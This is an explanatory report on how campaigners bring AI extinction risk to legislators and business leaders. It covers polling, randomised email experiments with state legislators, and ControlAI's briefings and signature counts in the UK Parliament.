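# Public outreach on AI risk to business owners and policymakers: which messages and formats reach them

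## What AI risk outreach is and how its effects are measured

AI risk outreach is the work of persuading people who can influence policy that advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous and that they should act on the danger. Some of it concerns extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. These warnings usually centre on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks and that people might fail to control. Other outreach concerns present-day harms that people already see or expect soon, such as job loss or damage to children.

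Non-profit groups do much of the outreach on AI risk. Two American groups, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, have organised public statements. The London group ControlAI briefs politicians, and the Seismic Foundation studies how to raise public concern. Academics and former employees of AI companies also warn about the risks.

Campaigners ask different things of different audiences. They ask lawmakers (elected or appointed members of a legislature, including members of the House of Lords) and their staff to attend a briefing, a private meeting in which an outside group explains the issue. They may then ask the lawmaker to sign a statement, put a question to the government or sponsor a bill. Ministers can draft laws and negotiate with other countries, so campaigners ask them for binding rules or a treaty. Business owners and executives can also sign statements, speak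 to politicians as employers or change how their firms buy and use AI. Campaigners usually ask less of voters, such as watching and sharing campaign material or writing to their representative.

### Two routes to policy

Campaigners can approach decision-makers directly, or they can raise public concern and count on decision-makers to notice. The direct approach involves few people, and a persuaded lawmaker can act on an issue that most voters ignore. But AI companies can also approach decision-makers directly, and they have more money to do so.

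That imbalance is the main argument for trying to influence policy through the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) base this argument on salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. They argue that elites and institutions decide policy when salience is low, which in the United States favours the technology lobby, and that politicians have to answer to voters when it is high. Their precedents include the nuclear-war film *The Day After* (1983) and the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), and they cite research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable policy outcome since 1945. That figure leaves out the groups that campaigned and got nothing, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Trippenbach and Scala also work at the Seismic Foundation, so they are arguing for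 the kind of work their employer does.

When outreach aims to influence policy through the public, an effect on the public does not prove an effect on policy, because lawmakers may not take up the issue. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which lawmakers come to discuss and act on an issue. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) point out that media scholars mostly study what the public pays attention to, policy scholars study what governments pay attention to, and few researchers study both together. They argue that the press has very little influence on what members of Congress think but a large influence on which problems they look at. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for instance, news coverage gave environmental and fishing advocates an opening to promote their own solutions, and Congress revised the law on oil pollution.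 However, Wolfe's study of American bills found that media attention affected how fast a bill became law but had no direct effect on whether it did.

Government also influences the public. As violent crime rose in the United States from the late 1960s, press coverage, public worry and congressional attention rose with it. Wolfe and colleagues write that during the burst of lawmaking in the mid-1980s, each of the three increased the others, and that this cycle continued after the crime rate had stopped rising. Such feedback makes it hard to credit a change to any one cause. If public concern about AI rises in the same month as a congressional hearing, either may have prompted the other, or some piece of news may have caused both.

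### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Most later campaigns build on two documents from 2023. In an open letter published that March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no laboratory paused its training.

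In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio also signed this statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI research, and the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

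Those three names are much of the reason the statement has been used for so long. A lawmaker who hears about extinction from a campaign group may suspect exaggeration, but is less likely to suspect it from executives whose own products are at issue. ControlAI uses the statement this way in its briefings in the UK Parliament. The statement was also easy to sign because it includes no particular measure, but this means that a signature commits nobody to supporting any law. Trippenbach and colleagues consider it the most successful effort so far at winning public and media attention, although they also argue that extinction warnings fail to mobilise people.

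### Where AI ranks among public concerns

AI barely registers on the strictest measure of public concern, a monthly Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. Gallup has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% and had not been higher in any month since March. Some worry about AI may be counted under unemployment, but that category was also at 1%.

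Giving respondents a list of issues does little to raise the share who name AI if they may choose only one. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) polled 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts in May, and 1% picked AI as the issue that Congress should make its top priority.

More people name AI when they can choose several issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October poll of 1,119 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. Most of the gap between 1% and 35% is probably due to the form of the question. Some of it may be real change, since prominent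 warnings about AI came in September and Gallup's poll for that month is dated the 1st, but we can't tell how much from these two figures.

AI was not among the British public's top five issues in November 2026. Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) reports immigration and inflation tied for first at 37% and the health service fifth at 17%, so AI was at most 17%.

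People are still worried about the technology. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the US government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters think the Trump administration and Congress take AI risks too lightly. Democrats are more worried than Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

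The public is worried about AI and wants rules for it, but few people consider it their top issue. For outreach that tries to influence politicians through the public, how high voters rank AI matters more than how much they worry about it, because politicians can safely neglect something that voters dislike but do not vote on. Congressional staff seem to recognise that AI ranks low. In the April edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior staffers, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be.

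### A ladder of outcomes

Outreach can succeed in very different senses, and campaigners tend to report whichever success they can count. It helps to put the possible outcomes in order:

1. **Seen.** The message arrives in an inbox, a social media feed or a diary.
2. **Opened or watched.** The person gives it some time.
3. **Believed.** The person's view of the risk, or of what to do about it, changes.
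4. **Publicly endorsed.** The person signs a statement or takes a position on the record.
5. **Raised in the legislature.** A lawmaker asks a question, holds a debate or hearing, or introduces a bill.
6. **Made law.**

There is plenty of evidence on the lowest-level outcomes, such as clicks, because software counts them, but little on the highest-level ones, which are few and each have many causes. People also don't always reach these outcomes in order. For example, a lawmaker can sign a statement as a favour to a colleague without believing it.

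Success on a low rung does not guarantee success on a higher one. Suppose a group invites 200 lawmakers to a breakfast talk on AI and randomly assigns each of them one of two invitations. Of the 100 whose invitation advertises a famous actor, 40 attend, but most come to meet the actor, and only one later endorses the group's statement. Of the 100 whose invitation advertises a discussion of draft legislation, 15 attend and five later endorse the statement. A campaign that judged its invitations by attendance would drop the one that produced more endorsements. If none of the six endorsers ever mentions AI in the chamber, both invitations score zero on the fifth rung.

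### What each kind of study can establish

The breakfast example is a field experiment, which randomly assigns people in their normal setting to different treatments. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else (party, age, prior interest in AI), so a difference in what they do afterwards comes from the treatment or from luck. This method gives the best evidence that outreach caused an action, but small numbers can make the result hard to interpret. If one of 100 lawmakers in one group gives an endorsement and five of 100 in the other do, luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five. Lawmakers also talk to each other, so a message sent to one group can reach the other.

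In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different messages and compare their answers. This method is well suited to comparing frames, meaning the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as economic competition or ethics. A related design varies policies instead of messages. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, roughly four times the gap on either of the other two features. The preference for safety was weaker among respondents with high incomes, university-level education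 and managerial or professional jobs, which is relevant to outreach aimed at executives.

With samples of that size, survey experiments can detect small differences. But respondents give a message more attention than they usually would at home, they usually answer within minutes, and their answers have no consequences. Lundgren and Tallberg learned which AI rules people prefer when asked, but not whether those people would write a letter about the issue or rank it above the price of food. The evidence goes no further than the third rung, belief, which is often measured the same afternoon.

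Before-and-after studies are cheaper but provide weaker evidence. The researcher asks the same people for their views before and after a message, without a comparison group. If agreement rises, the message may be the cause, but a news story may also have changed people's views, especially if the questionnaires were weeks apart. Respondents may also have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear, which is a bigger problem when the questionnaires are only minutes apart.

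In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how much they like what they are hearing. This is a good way to find the sentence at which an audience loses patience. But the groups are small and rarely representative, and people can like a sentence without changing their minds.

Many campaigns have run no study and have only their own records, typically a conversion rate, which is the share of people met who then do what the campaign asked. This rate is hard to interpret because people choose whether to accept a meeting, and those who accept are probably the most sympathetic to begin with. For example, if a group writes to 500 lawmakers, briefs the 100 who accept a meeting and gets 40 of them to sign, its conversion rate is 40%, but only 8% of the lawmakers it approached signed. If 30 of the 40 would have signed after the letter alone, the briefings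 produced only ten signatures. Measuring the briefings' effect would require a comparable set of lawmakers who got the letter but no briefing.

Percentages can also confuse readers because an increase can be relative or absolute. In the breakfast example, endorsements rose from 1% of invited lawmakers to 5%, which is a relative increase of 400% and an absolute increase of four percentage points, or four lawmakers. The relative figure sounds more impressive when the starting point is low, as it nearly always is when strangers write to politicians. A campaign can use the absolute figure to estimate how many more supporters to expect from the next hundred invitations.

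## An email experiment with US state legislators

Campaign groups that want to brief a lawmaker usually have to start by emailing someone who has never heard of them. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), by two Purdue University researchers, reports a field experiment that tested such emails about AI on the offices of nearly all US state legislators. The researchers wanted to know whether stories get lawmakers' attention as well as expert information does, even on a technical subject.

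### The six emails

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, working with an AI think tank, emailed about 7,300 legislative offices an invitation to a December webinar on AI for state legislators. Each office received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random.

The six versions combined three kinds of content with two frames. Some emails told a story about AI, others gave expert information and linked to a fact sheet, and the control emails gave background on the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind of content came in an economic version, about technological competition, and an ethical version, about AI's effects on society. In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff give two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition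 error.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. All of these are on the second rung of the ladder of outcomes. Clicks probably make up most of the total, since clicking takes much less time than attending a webinar.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. The ethical frame was as effective as the economic one among both Democrats and Republicans. Both results surprised Schiff and Schiff because governments had mostly responded to AI by seeking more expertise, through task forces and fellowships, and policy debate had mostly treated AI as a tool of innovation.

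The control email was easy to beat, though, because it offered busy people a link to the website of an organisation they had probably never heard of. The experiment shows that lawmakers' offices prefer material about AI to material about a think tank. The result would be more impressive if the control had been a competent email about AI.

### How many more offices responded

The 28% and 34% are relative increases, and the best clue to the absolute increases comes from Denmark. Senninger and Seeberg (2024, *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*) emailed candidates in local elections, and 25.3% clicked, a rate they describe as "on par" with that in Schiff and Schiff's experiment.

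Suppose, then, that a quarter of the American offices engaged and that the six groups were of equal size. About 2,430 offices would have received each kind of content, and the results would have been roughly these:

| Content of the email | Estimated share that engaged | Estimated number of offices |
|---|---|---|
| Background on the think tank | 21% | 505 |
| Expert information | 27% | 645 |
| Story | 28% | 675 |

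By this estimate, expert information won over about 140 more offices than the control did, and stories won over about 170 more, or six to seven in every hundred. Stories won over about 30 more offices than expert information, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three.

The true numbers may well be lower. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment in the spring of 2021. Only 18.7% opened the first email and 3.2% clicked the link in it, so it seems unlikely that a quarter of the same population clicked on an email about AI a few months later. Tracking errors may explain part of the gap. Some email servers block the tools that record opens and clicks, as Purtle and colleagues note, while some security software follows every link,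 which can look like a click. If 10% of offices engaged with Schiff and Schiff's emails, expert information led about 55 more offices to engage, and stories about 70 more.

Even the low estimate is a decent return on an email that costs almost nothing to send. But it is a return in clicks.

### Which legislatures engaged

Some US state legislatures meet for about a month a year, while others have long sessions and many full-time staff. Schiff and Schiff found that both stories and expert information got more engagement from offices in the better-resourced legislatures and from offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

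Legislators who have not dealt with AI before seem keen to learn about it, but many may work in legislatures with nobody to read the email. Schiff and Schiff call this a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most.

Both findings are also weaker than the main result because Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned the emails but could not randomly assign staff or laws to states. States with full-time legislatures tend to be large, and they differ from other states in many ways that could affect interest in AI. Offices with more staff also have more people who might click, so a higher rate in those offices doesn't necessarily mean the lawmakers themselves were more interested.

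### From clicks to support

Someone may click out of curiosity, or an aide may click to be thorough or to prepare arguments against the sender. Some trials of lobbying track lawmakers' votes and bill sponsorship, but Schiff and Schiff's measures end with the webinar.

An experiment on climate policy suggests that getting politicians interested does not necessarily get them to act. For *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026) worked with a University of Oxford programme that invited politicians from 1,651 local governments in six countries to a webinar in April 2021. Some invitations came from a climate scientist and others from a fellow politician. Five days after the event, the organisers asked everyone to register a pledge to cut emissions. Pereira and colleagues had expected the fellow politician's invitations to do better, but the scientist's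 attracted more interest in every country except the United States. They did not lead to more pledges. If the study had stopped at the webinar, as Schiff and Schiff's did, the scientist would have seemed the better choice for a campaign seeking commitments.

Schiff and Schiff's AI emails would probably do worse today. They sent them about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most legislators had little reason to think about AI. Chinnu Parinandi, a co-author of a study of state AI policy that ended in 2022, told the Niskanen Center that the researchers had identified 181 AI bills across the states, and that the field had since moved "light years" ahead. An email about AI in 2026 competes with many others on the subject. Many more states also have AI laws now, and in 2021 offices in states with such laws were less responsive. However, a lawmaker who now hears about AI from voters might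 have more reason to open the emails. The finding that frame and party made no difference may also be out of date, since AI policy in the states looked fairly bipartisan at the time.

None of the reported stories was about extinction risk, which is the biggest gap for anyone campaigning on it. Robert Williams is a real person who had already been arrested, whereas extinction has no victims yet, so a campaigner has to tell a story about the future or about someone who fears it. Legislators might engage more with such a story because the stakes are higher, or less because they don't believe it, and the experiment didn't test which.

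The story about China is even less of a warning, because it may persuade a legislator that the United States should develop AI faster and regulate it less. Campaigners for limits on superintelligence therefore can't assume that a legislator who engaged with that email is interested in their cause.

### Stories against statistics

Other experiments on politicians seem to disagree about whether stories or numbers work better. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each email contained and what the researchers compared it with.

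Senninger and Seeberg's experiment is the best evidence for using numbers. In October 2021, a month before the Danish local elections, they emailed 6,281 candidates and offered each a short report on either climate change or public schools in the candidate's region. Each email advertised one of four kinds of information. When it advertised statistics, 26.9% of candidates clicked, compared with 26.5% for public opinion, 24.4% for the positions of political parties and 23.2% for media coverage. Senninger and Seeberg had predicted that candidates would care most about what rival parties were saying.

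The differences were small, and only the gap between statistics and media coverage is clearly not due to chance. The differences were larger among incumbents, of whom 28.9% clicked for statistics and 18.9% for media coverage. In interviews, politicians told Senninger and Seeberg that they learn about problems from citizens and then turn to statistics to understand them. Statistics may have done slightly better because the emails came from university researchers, whom people expect to have good figures.

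The Danish experiment can't show that statistics work better than stories, because none of its emails told a story about a person. The emails didn't contain any statistics either. They were a few sentences long and told the candidate that statistics were available through a link.

Elizabeth Long and Jessica Pugel of Penn State University described 78 randomised trials on officials and their staff in a talk published as Quorum's *Research-Backed Tips for Emailing Legislators and Staff*. In one trial, an email that opened with statistics about the problem got about half as many clicks as emails that opened with a pleasantry or the researcher's self-introduction. This is compatible with the Danish result, because a politician may want good figures and still prefer an email that reads as if a person wrote it.

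Quorum sells the software the team used. Long and Pugel chose their examples to illustrate lessons, and some of the results were not statistically significant. Their individual figures are best treated as suggestive.

The team's published work on stories is more solid. Long and colleagues (2024), in *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers’ engagement*, ran five trials of emails with fact sheets on substance use. According to Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to state and federal policymakers who had already shown an interest in the subject. The results depended on whose story it was:

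- When senders wrote about their own experience of substance use, or about why they had come to study it, recipients clicked on the fact sheet more often than when the email had no story. The result for personal experience only just reached statistical significance.
- In two trials where senders told someone else's story, recipients opened the email less, replied less and clicked less.
- A fifth trial complicated the picture. Emails with a story of personal experience got more replies than the control whoever sent them, but only those from the story's own author got more opens.

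Long suggests that policymakers may find it inauthentic when someone tells another person's story. That seems plausible, but the think tank in Schiff and Schiff's experiment told other people's stories, and its emails did well.

Differences between the control groups probably explain much of this conflict. Long and colleagues compared an email containing a fact sheet and a story with one containing the same kind of fact sheet but no story, so they measured what the story added. Schiff and Schiff compared a story about AI with background on a think tank, so the gain they found could have come from the subject rather than the storytelling. Expert information without a story produced nearly the same gain, which supports this explanation.

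A story can also get legislators' attention without winning their support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Purtle and colleagues describe the pattern in a survey experiment on childcare, in which fictional stories about people affected by the issue raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans.

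Democratic and Republican legislators can also respond differently to statistics. In a trial, Purtle and colleagues emailed some legislators national figures on child maltreatment and others figures for their state. A third group got the state figures plus an estimate of what maltreatment costs the state's public services, with a subject line that mentioned the economic impact. The open rate for the first email was 28.4% among Democrats sent the cost estimate and 19.3% among those sent national figures. Among Republicans, the rates were 17.4% and 17.8%. The lowest rate among Republicans was 11.3%, for state figures without the cost estimate, even though Republican legislators had told researchers in an earlier survey that they valued economic evidence and local data.

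The trial provides weaker evidence than its size suggests. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version of the email so that legislators who worked together would not compare versions. This meant the trial compared 50 states rather than 6,509 individual legislators. Once the analysis allowed for similarities between legislators in the same state, the effect on whether they opened the email was no longer statistically significant. The cost figures also made no difference to the click rate, which was about 3% in every group.

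### Subject line, content and recipients

The subject line affects who opens an email, but more opens do not always lead to more clicks. In Purtle and colleagues' trial, the extra Democrats who opened the email didn't go on to read the policy brief. Long and Pugel found that subject lines with the word "research" got slightly fewer opens than vague ones such as "regarding", but many more clicks on the research. They think recipients felt misled when an email with a vague subject line turned out to introduce a fact sheet. A subject line with the phrase "shocking policy considerations" did worse than a plain one. Adding the lawmaker's name or state usually helped.

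Alarm has a similar drawback. Long and Pugel found that a subject line mentioning threats got more opens than one mentioning new solutions. But when they compared two emails about children's safety online, the email that emphasized the danger got more opens, while the one that described feasible measures got more clicks. A sender warning about extinction risk should probably put a specific request near the top, such as a meeting or support for a particular bill. No trial has tested this with extinction risk, so the suggestion is a guess based on results from other subjects.

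The email should be short and look like ordinary correspondence. In one of the Penn State trials, a plain email from a named person got seven times as many clicks as a newsletter-style version. Most people who open an email never click a link, so Purtle and colleagues advise putting the main evidence in the text rather than behind a link.

A personal story is worth including if the sender has one. Former employees of AI companies could explain what they saw and why they left, which is close to the kind of story that worked in Long and colleagues' trials. A campaigner without such experience could write a sentence or two on why they work on the problem, which is less risky than retelling someone else's story.

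Local polling may also help when it supports the sender's position. Pereira and colleagues gave some politicians figures on local support for climate action. The figures did not raise interest overall, but the higher the local support, the more interested American recipients were in the webinar and the more willing they were to make commitments. Public opinion was also among the more popular offers in Denmark. Most Americans want AI companies to meet safety standards, so state or district figures on that question would be reasonable to test.

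The choice of recipients may matter more than the wording. Long and Pugel estimate that about 20% of officials and staff open every email and 45% never open any, so better wording can change the behaviour of only the remaining 35%. Writing to members of relevant committees increased engagement on three of the four subjects they tested, but writing to lawmakers who had often mentioned the issue in public had inconsistent results. For AI, a sensible list would start with members of technology committees in well-staffed legislatures, especially in states that have passed few AI laws. If a campaign needs to reach a particular lawmaker who never opens such emails, it will have to telephone the office or find someone to make an introduction.

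## ControlAI's briefings in the UK Parliament

Schiff and Schiff could track the effects of their emails only as far as a click or a webinar. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has got much further with lawmakers in the UK. It began offering them private briefings on extinction risk in late 2024. By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its campaign statement, and in September an MP introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. But because ControlAI ran a campaign rather than an experiment, it is harder to tell how much of this it caused.

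### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, has published two accounts of the briefing method. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) covers the period to mid-May 2025, and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* extends the account to February 2026.

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for lawmakers with an interest in AI, found this slow, and turned to cold emails. More lawmakers accepted than the team expected. When a lawmaker didn't answer, the team kept writing, because an overloaded office tends to deal with whatever is at the top of the inbox. García Martínez reports that nobody was angry about this and some people were grateful, though anyone who was annoyed may have deleted the emails without replying.

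Lawmakers who accepted got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two advisers. Of the 140 first briefings up to February 2026, 126 were with lawmakers and 14 with staff alone. MPs accounted for 42% of the total, members of the House of Lords for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%.

Few of these lawmakers had anyone else to explain AI to them. MPs typically have three to five staff, who mostly handle constituents' problems, and some peers have none. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, often from using ChatGPT for small tasks. Poorly staffed offices engaged less with Schiff and Schiff's emails, but ControlAI's experience suggests that lawmakers with little help may still welcome someone who answers basic questions in person.

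The advisers then ask the lawmaker to sign a statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It also calls on the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

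At the end of each meeting, García Martínez tries to ask which colleagues might be interested, and requests an introduction if they prove hard to reach. Follow-up meetings cover specific initiatives, such as a speech or an amendment.

### The pitch

ControlAI's advisers open by quoting the 2023 extinction statement and handing over the list of signatories. They explain who Hinton and Bengio are, point out the heads of the three leading laboratories, and then explain why these people are worried. If the advisers opened by claiming themselves that AI could kill everyone, a lawmaker would ask how, and they would have to defend scenarios that sound far-fetched to a newcomer.

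The advisers avoid terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems" in their explanation. They use lines that a lawmaker can remember, because anyone who signs will have to explain the decision to constituents and colleagues. One is that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI system learns from data, and even its developers can't see how it works by inspecting it. The advisers also quote a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that "maybe" 3% of how AI systems work is understood. They compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them.

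To show that voters care, the advisers bring polls and recent press articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped run, 79% of respondents supported a UK regulator for AI and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. These figures measure support for regulation rather than how important the issue is to voters.

Some lawmakers suspect that executives talk about extinction to attract investors. The advisers reply that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to issue similar warnings. Others have only seen AI do trivial things. One staffer called ChatGPT "only good for chicken recipes". One lawmaker was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests responding by asking whether boards always prevent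 harm.

The end of the briefing changed after a lawmaker interrupted to ask what one person could do about the problem. García Martínez now tries to mention practical next steps earlier, so that the lawmaker doesn't leave with "just a huge problem". This fits Long and Pugel's finding about feasible measures in emails.

ControlAI gives every party the same message, and García Martínez found that a lawmaker's background usually mattered more to a meeting than their party did. The team keeps about 80% of the pitch constant and uses the rest to try out new arguments. This is sensible, but the advisers judged what worked from lawmakers' reactions and never compared different versions of the briefing on similar groups. The briefings may work mostly because of the list of signatories, or because of good manners.

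### How many lawmakers signed

By mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign, which would be roughly 25 people. The best later figures come from a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by the user lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on the draft. The two writers disclose all this in the post, and much of their data comes from ControlAI.

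The post counts 125 signatories as of 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. The conversion rate among lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they met its advisers had risen to about 48.5%.

García Martínez attributes the growing support to a longer list of names, which made signing feel safer, and to signatories introducing their colleagues. If so, the higher rate partly reflects a friendlier audience rather than a better briefing. Lawmakers briefed in spring 2025 had also had another year to make up their minds.

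The rate also implies that briefings don't account for all the signatures. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings, and 48.5% of 160 is about 78. So perhaps 45 of the 125 lawmakers signed without a meeting, or before theirs began. Some may have signed because a colleague had been briefed, in which case the briefings contributed indirectly. Others may already have agreed with the statement.

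The share of all lawmakers who signed is much smaller than the conversion rate. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, writes that the campaign began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. About 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons, had signed by May 2026.

This is still a lot of signatures for a small team. About three advisers worked on the UK campaign for 16 months by lgonza's count, or four adviser-years, so ControlAI gained about 31 signatories per adviser-year. Counting from the first briefings in September 2024 lowers the figure to 25. ControlAI had 9 to 15 staff in all, which gives six to ten signatories per staff-year, although many of those staff worked on the media or on other countries.

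ControlAI also gives members of the public an online tool for writing to their representatives. Its UK subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, which led to 5 to 10 signatories, according to lgonza's post. That is one signatory for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for every two briefings. The emails probably had more effect than this, because García Martínez believes they also made MPs readier to accept a meeting. When an MP hears from constituents and then signs at a briefing, the signature is credited to the briefing, so the effects of the two methods are hard to separate.

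Recruitment seems to have slowed since the end of 2025. ControlAI passed 100 supporters around December, having added about 75 in seven months, or 11 a month. It added at most 25 in the next five months. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125" at the end of July 2026. García Martínez's early 2026 claim that the message was spreading "faster and faster" may be true of speeches and press coverage, but not of signatures. The most sympathetic lawmakers may have signed already. The advisers had also begun to spend their time on the harder task of persuading supporters of regulation to back a ban.

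### Eight other campaigns

The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it "at or near the top" for how quickly it recruited lawmakers. Most of the eight are poor comparisons. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors, who don't make national law, and Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters. Results UK counts lawmakers who belong to parliamentary groups, while the Conservative Environment Network asks MPs to affiliate with broad principles. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group was a faction of MPs with no outside staff.

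The other three campaigns asked lawmakers to back a specific demand. Zero Hour has sought support for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. The People's Pledge campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on European Union membership. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, called for a climate change law. The table uses the post's figures but counts only MPs, since two of these campaigns recruited only MPs.

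| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | Staff working on Parliament | MPs per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 3 | 12 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

On this measure, ControlAI ranks behind Zero Hour and the People's Pledge. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI's advisers gave more than half of their briefings to peers and devolved lawmakers. If 42% of their time went to MPs, the figure rises to about 27, within the range of both other campaigns. ControlAI therefore did well, but no better than other small campaigns with a clear demand.

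The post rates ControlAI higher mainly because the campaign's subject was new. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and adopted a net zero target, and it had 75,523 registered supporters. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, and polls showed 61% support for a referendum before that campaign began. ControlAI had neither an established cause nor a public movement, which does count in its favour.

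However, a new subject can also make signing easier. In 2026 no party opposed preventing extinction by AI, and no group of voters would punish an MP for worrying about it. ControlAI's request seems to require less commitment than that of the People's Pledge, although the post rates ControlAI's as "high" and the People's Pledge's as "moderate". In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party leadership to vote for a referendum, whereas a Labour MP who signs ControlAI's statement is asking a Labour government to keep its promise.

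The older campaigns have also had more effect on the law. A climate change bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the Big Ask began, and it became law in 2008. According to the post, the People's Pledge, which contributed to a constitutional change, achieved far more than ControlAI has so far.

### Speeches, an amendment and a bill

The best evidence that the briefings influenced anyone is what lawmakers later said in Parliament. On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords held a short debate on keeping advanced AI controllable (official transcript republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Fairfax of Cameron, the Conservative who opened the debate, thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international ban. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick,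 from Labour, thanked ControlAI's advisers for their briefings, from which she had learned that no technical solution was in sight.

ControlAI had wanted lines that lawmakers would repeat, and other peers used material from the pitch without saying where they got it. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee told the committee that modern AI systems are not built piece by piece "but grown". Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park quoted both the 2023 statement and Amodei's 3%.

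ControlAI's role in causing the debate is less clear. Lord Fairfax told the committee that he had first spoken about the subject in his twenties and had raised it again two years earlier, before ControlAI's campaign began. His question to the government quoted a warning about autonomous AI from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and he might well have asked it without the campaign. Several speakers also raised concerns of their own. Baroness Kidron talked mostly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, who was sceptical about human-level AI, talked about power cuts and flood warnings.

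Lord Leong replied for the government. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, a state body that had tested more than 30 advanced models, and to funding of up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. He argued that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, and doubted that a single bill could cover everything. He did not offer a ban or a treaty. Ministers faced the subject again that month in a second Lords debate, on an international moratorium.

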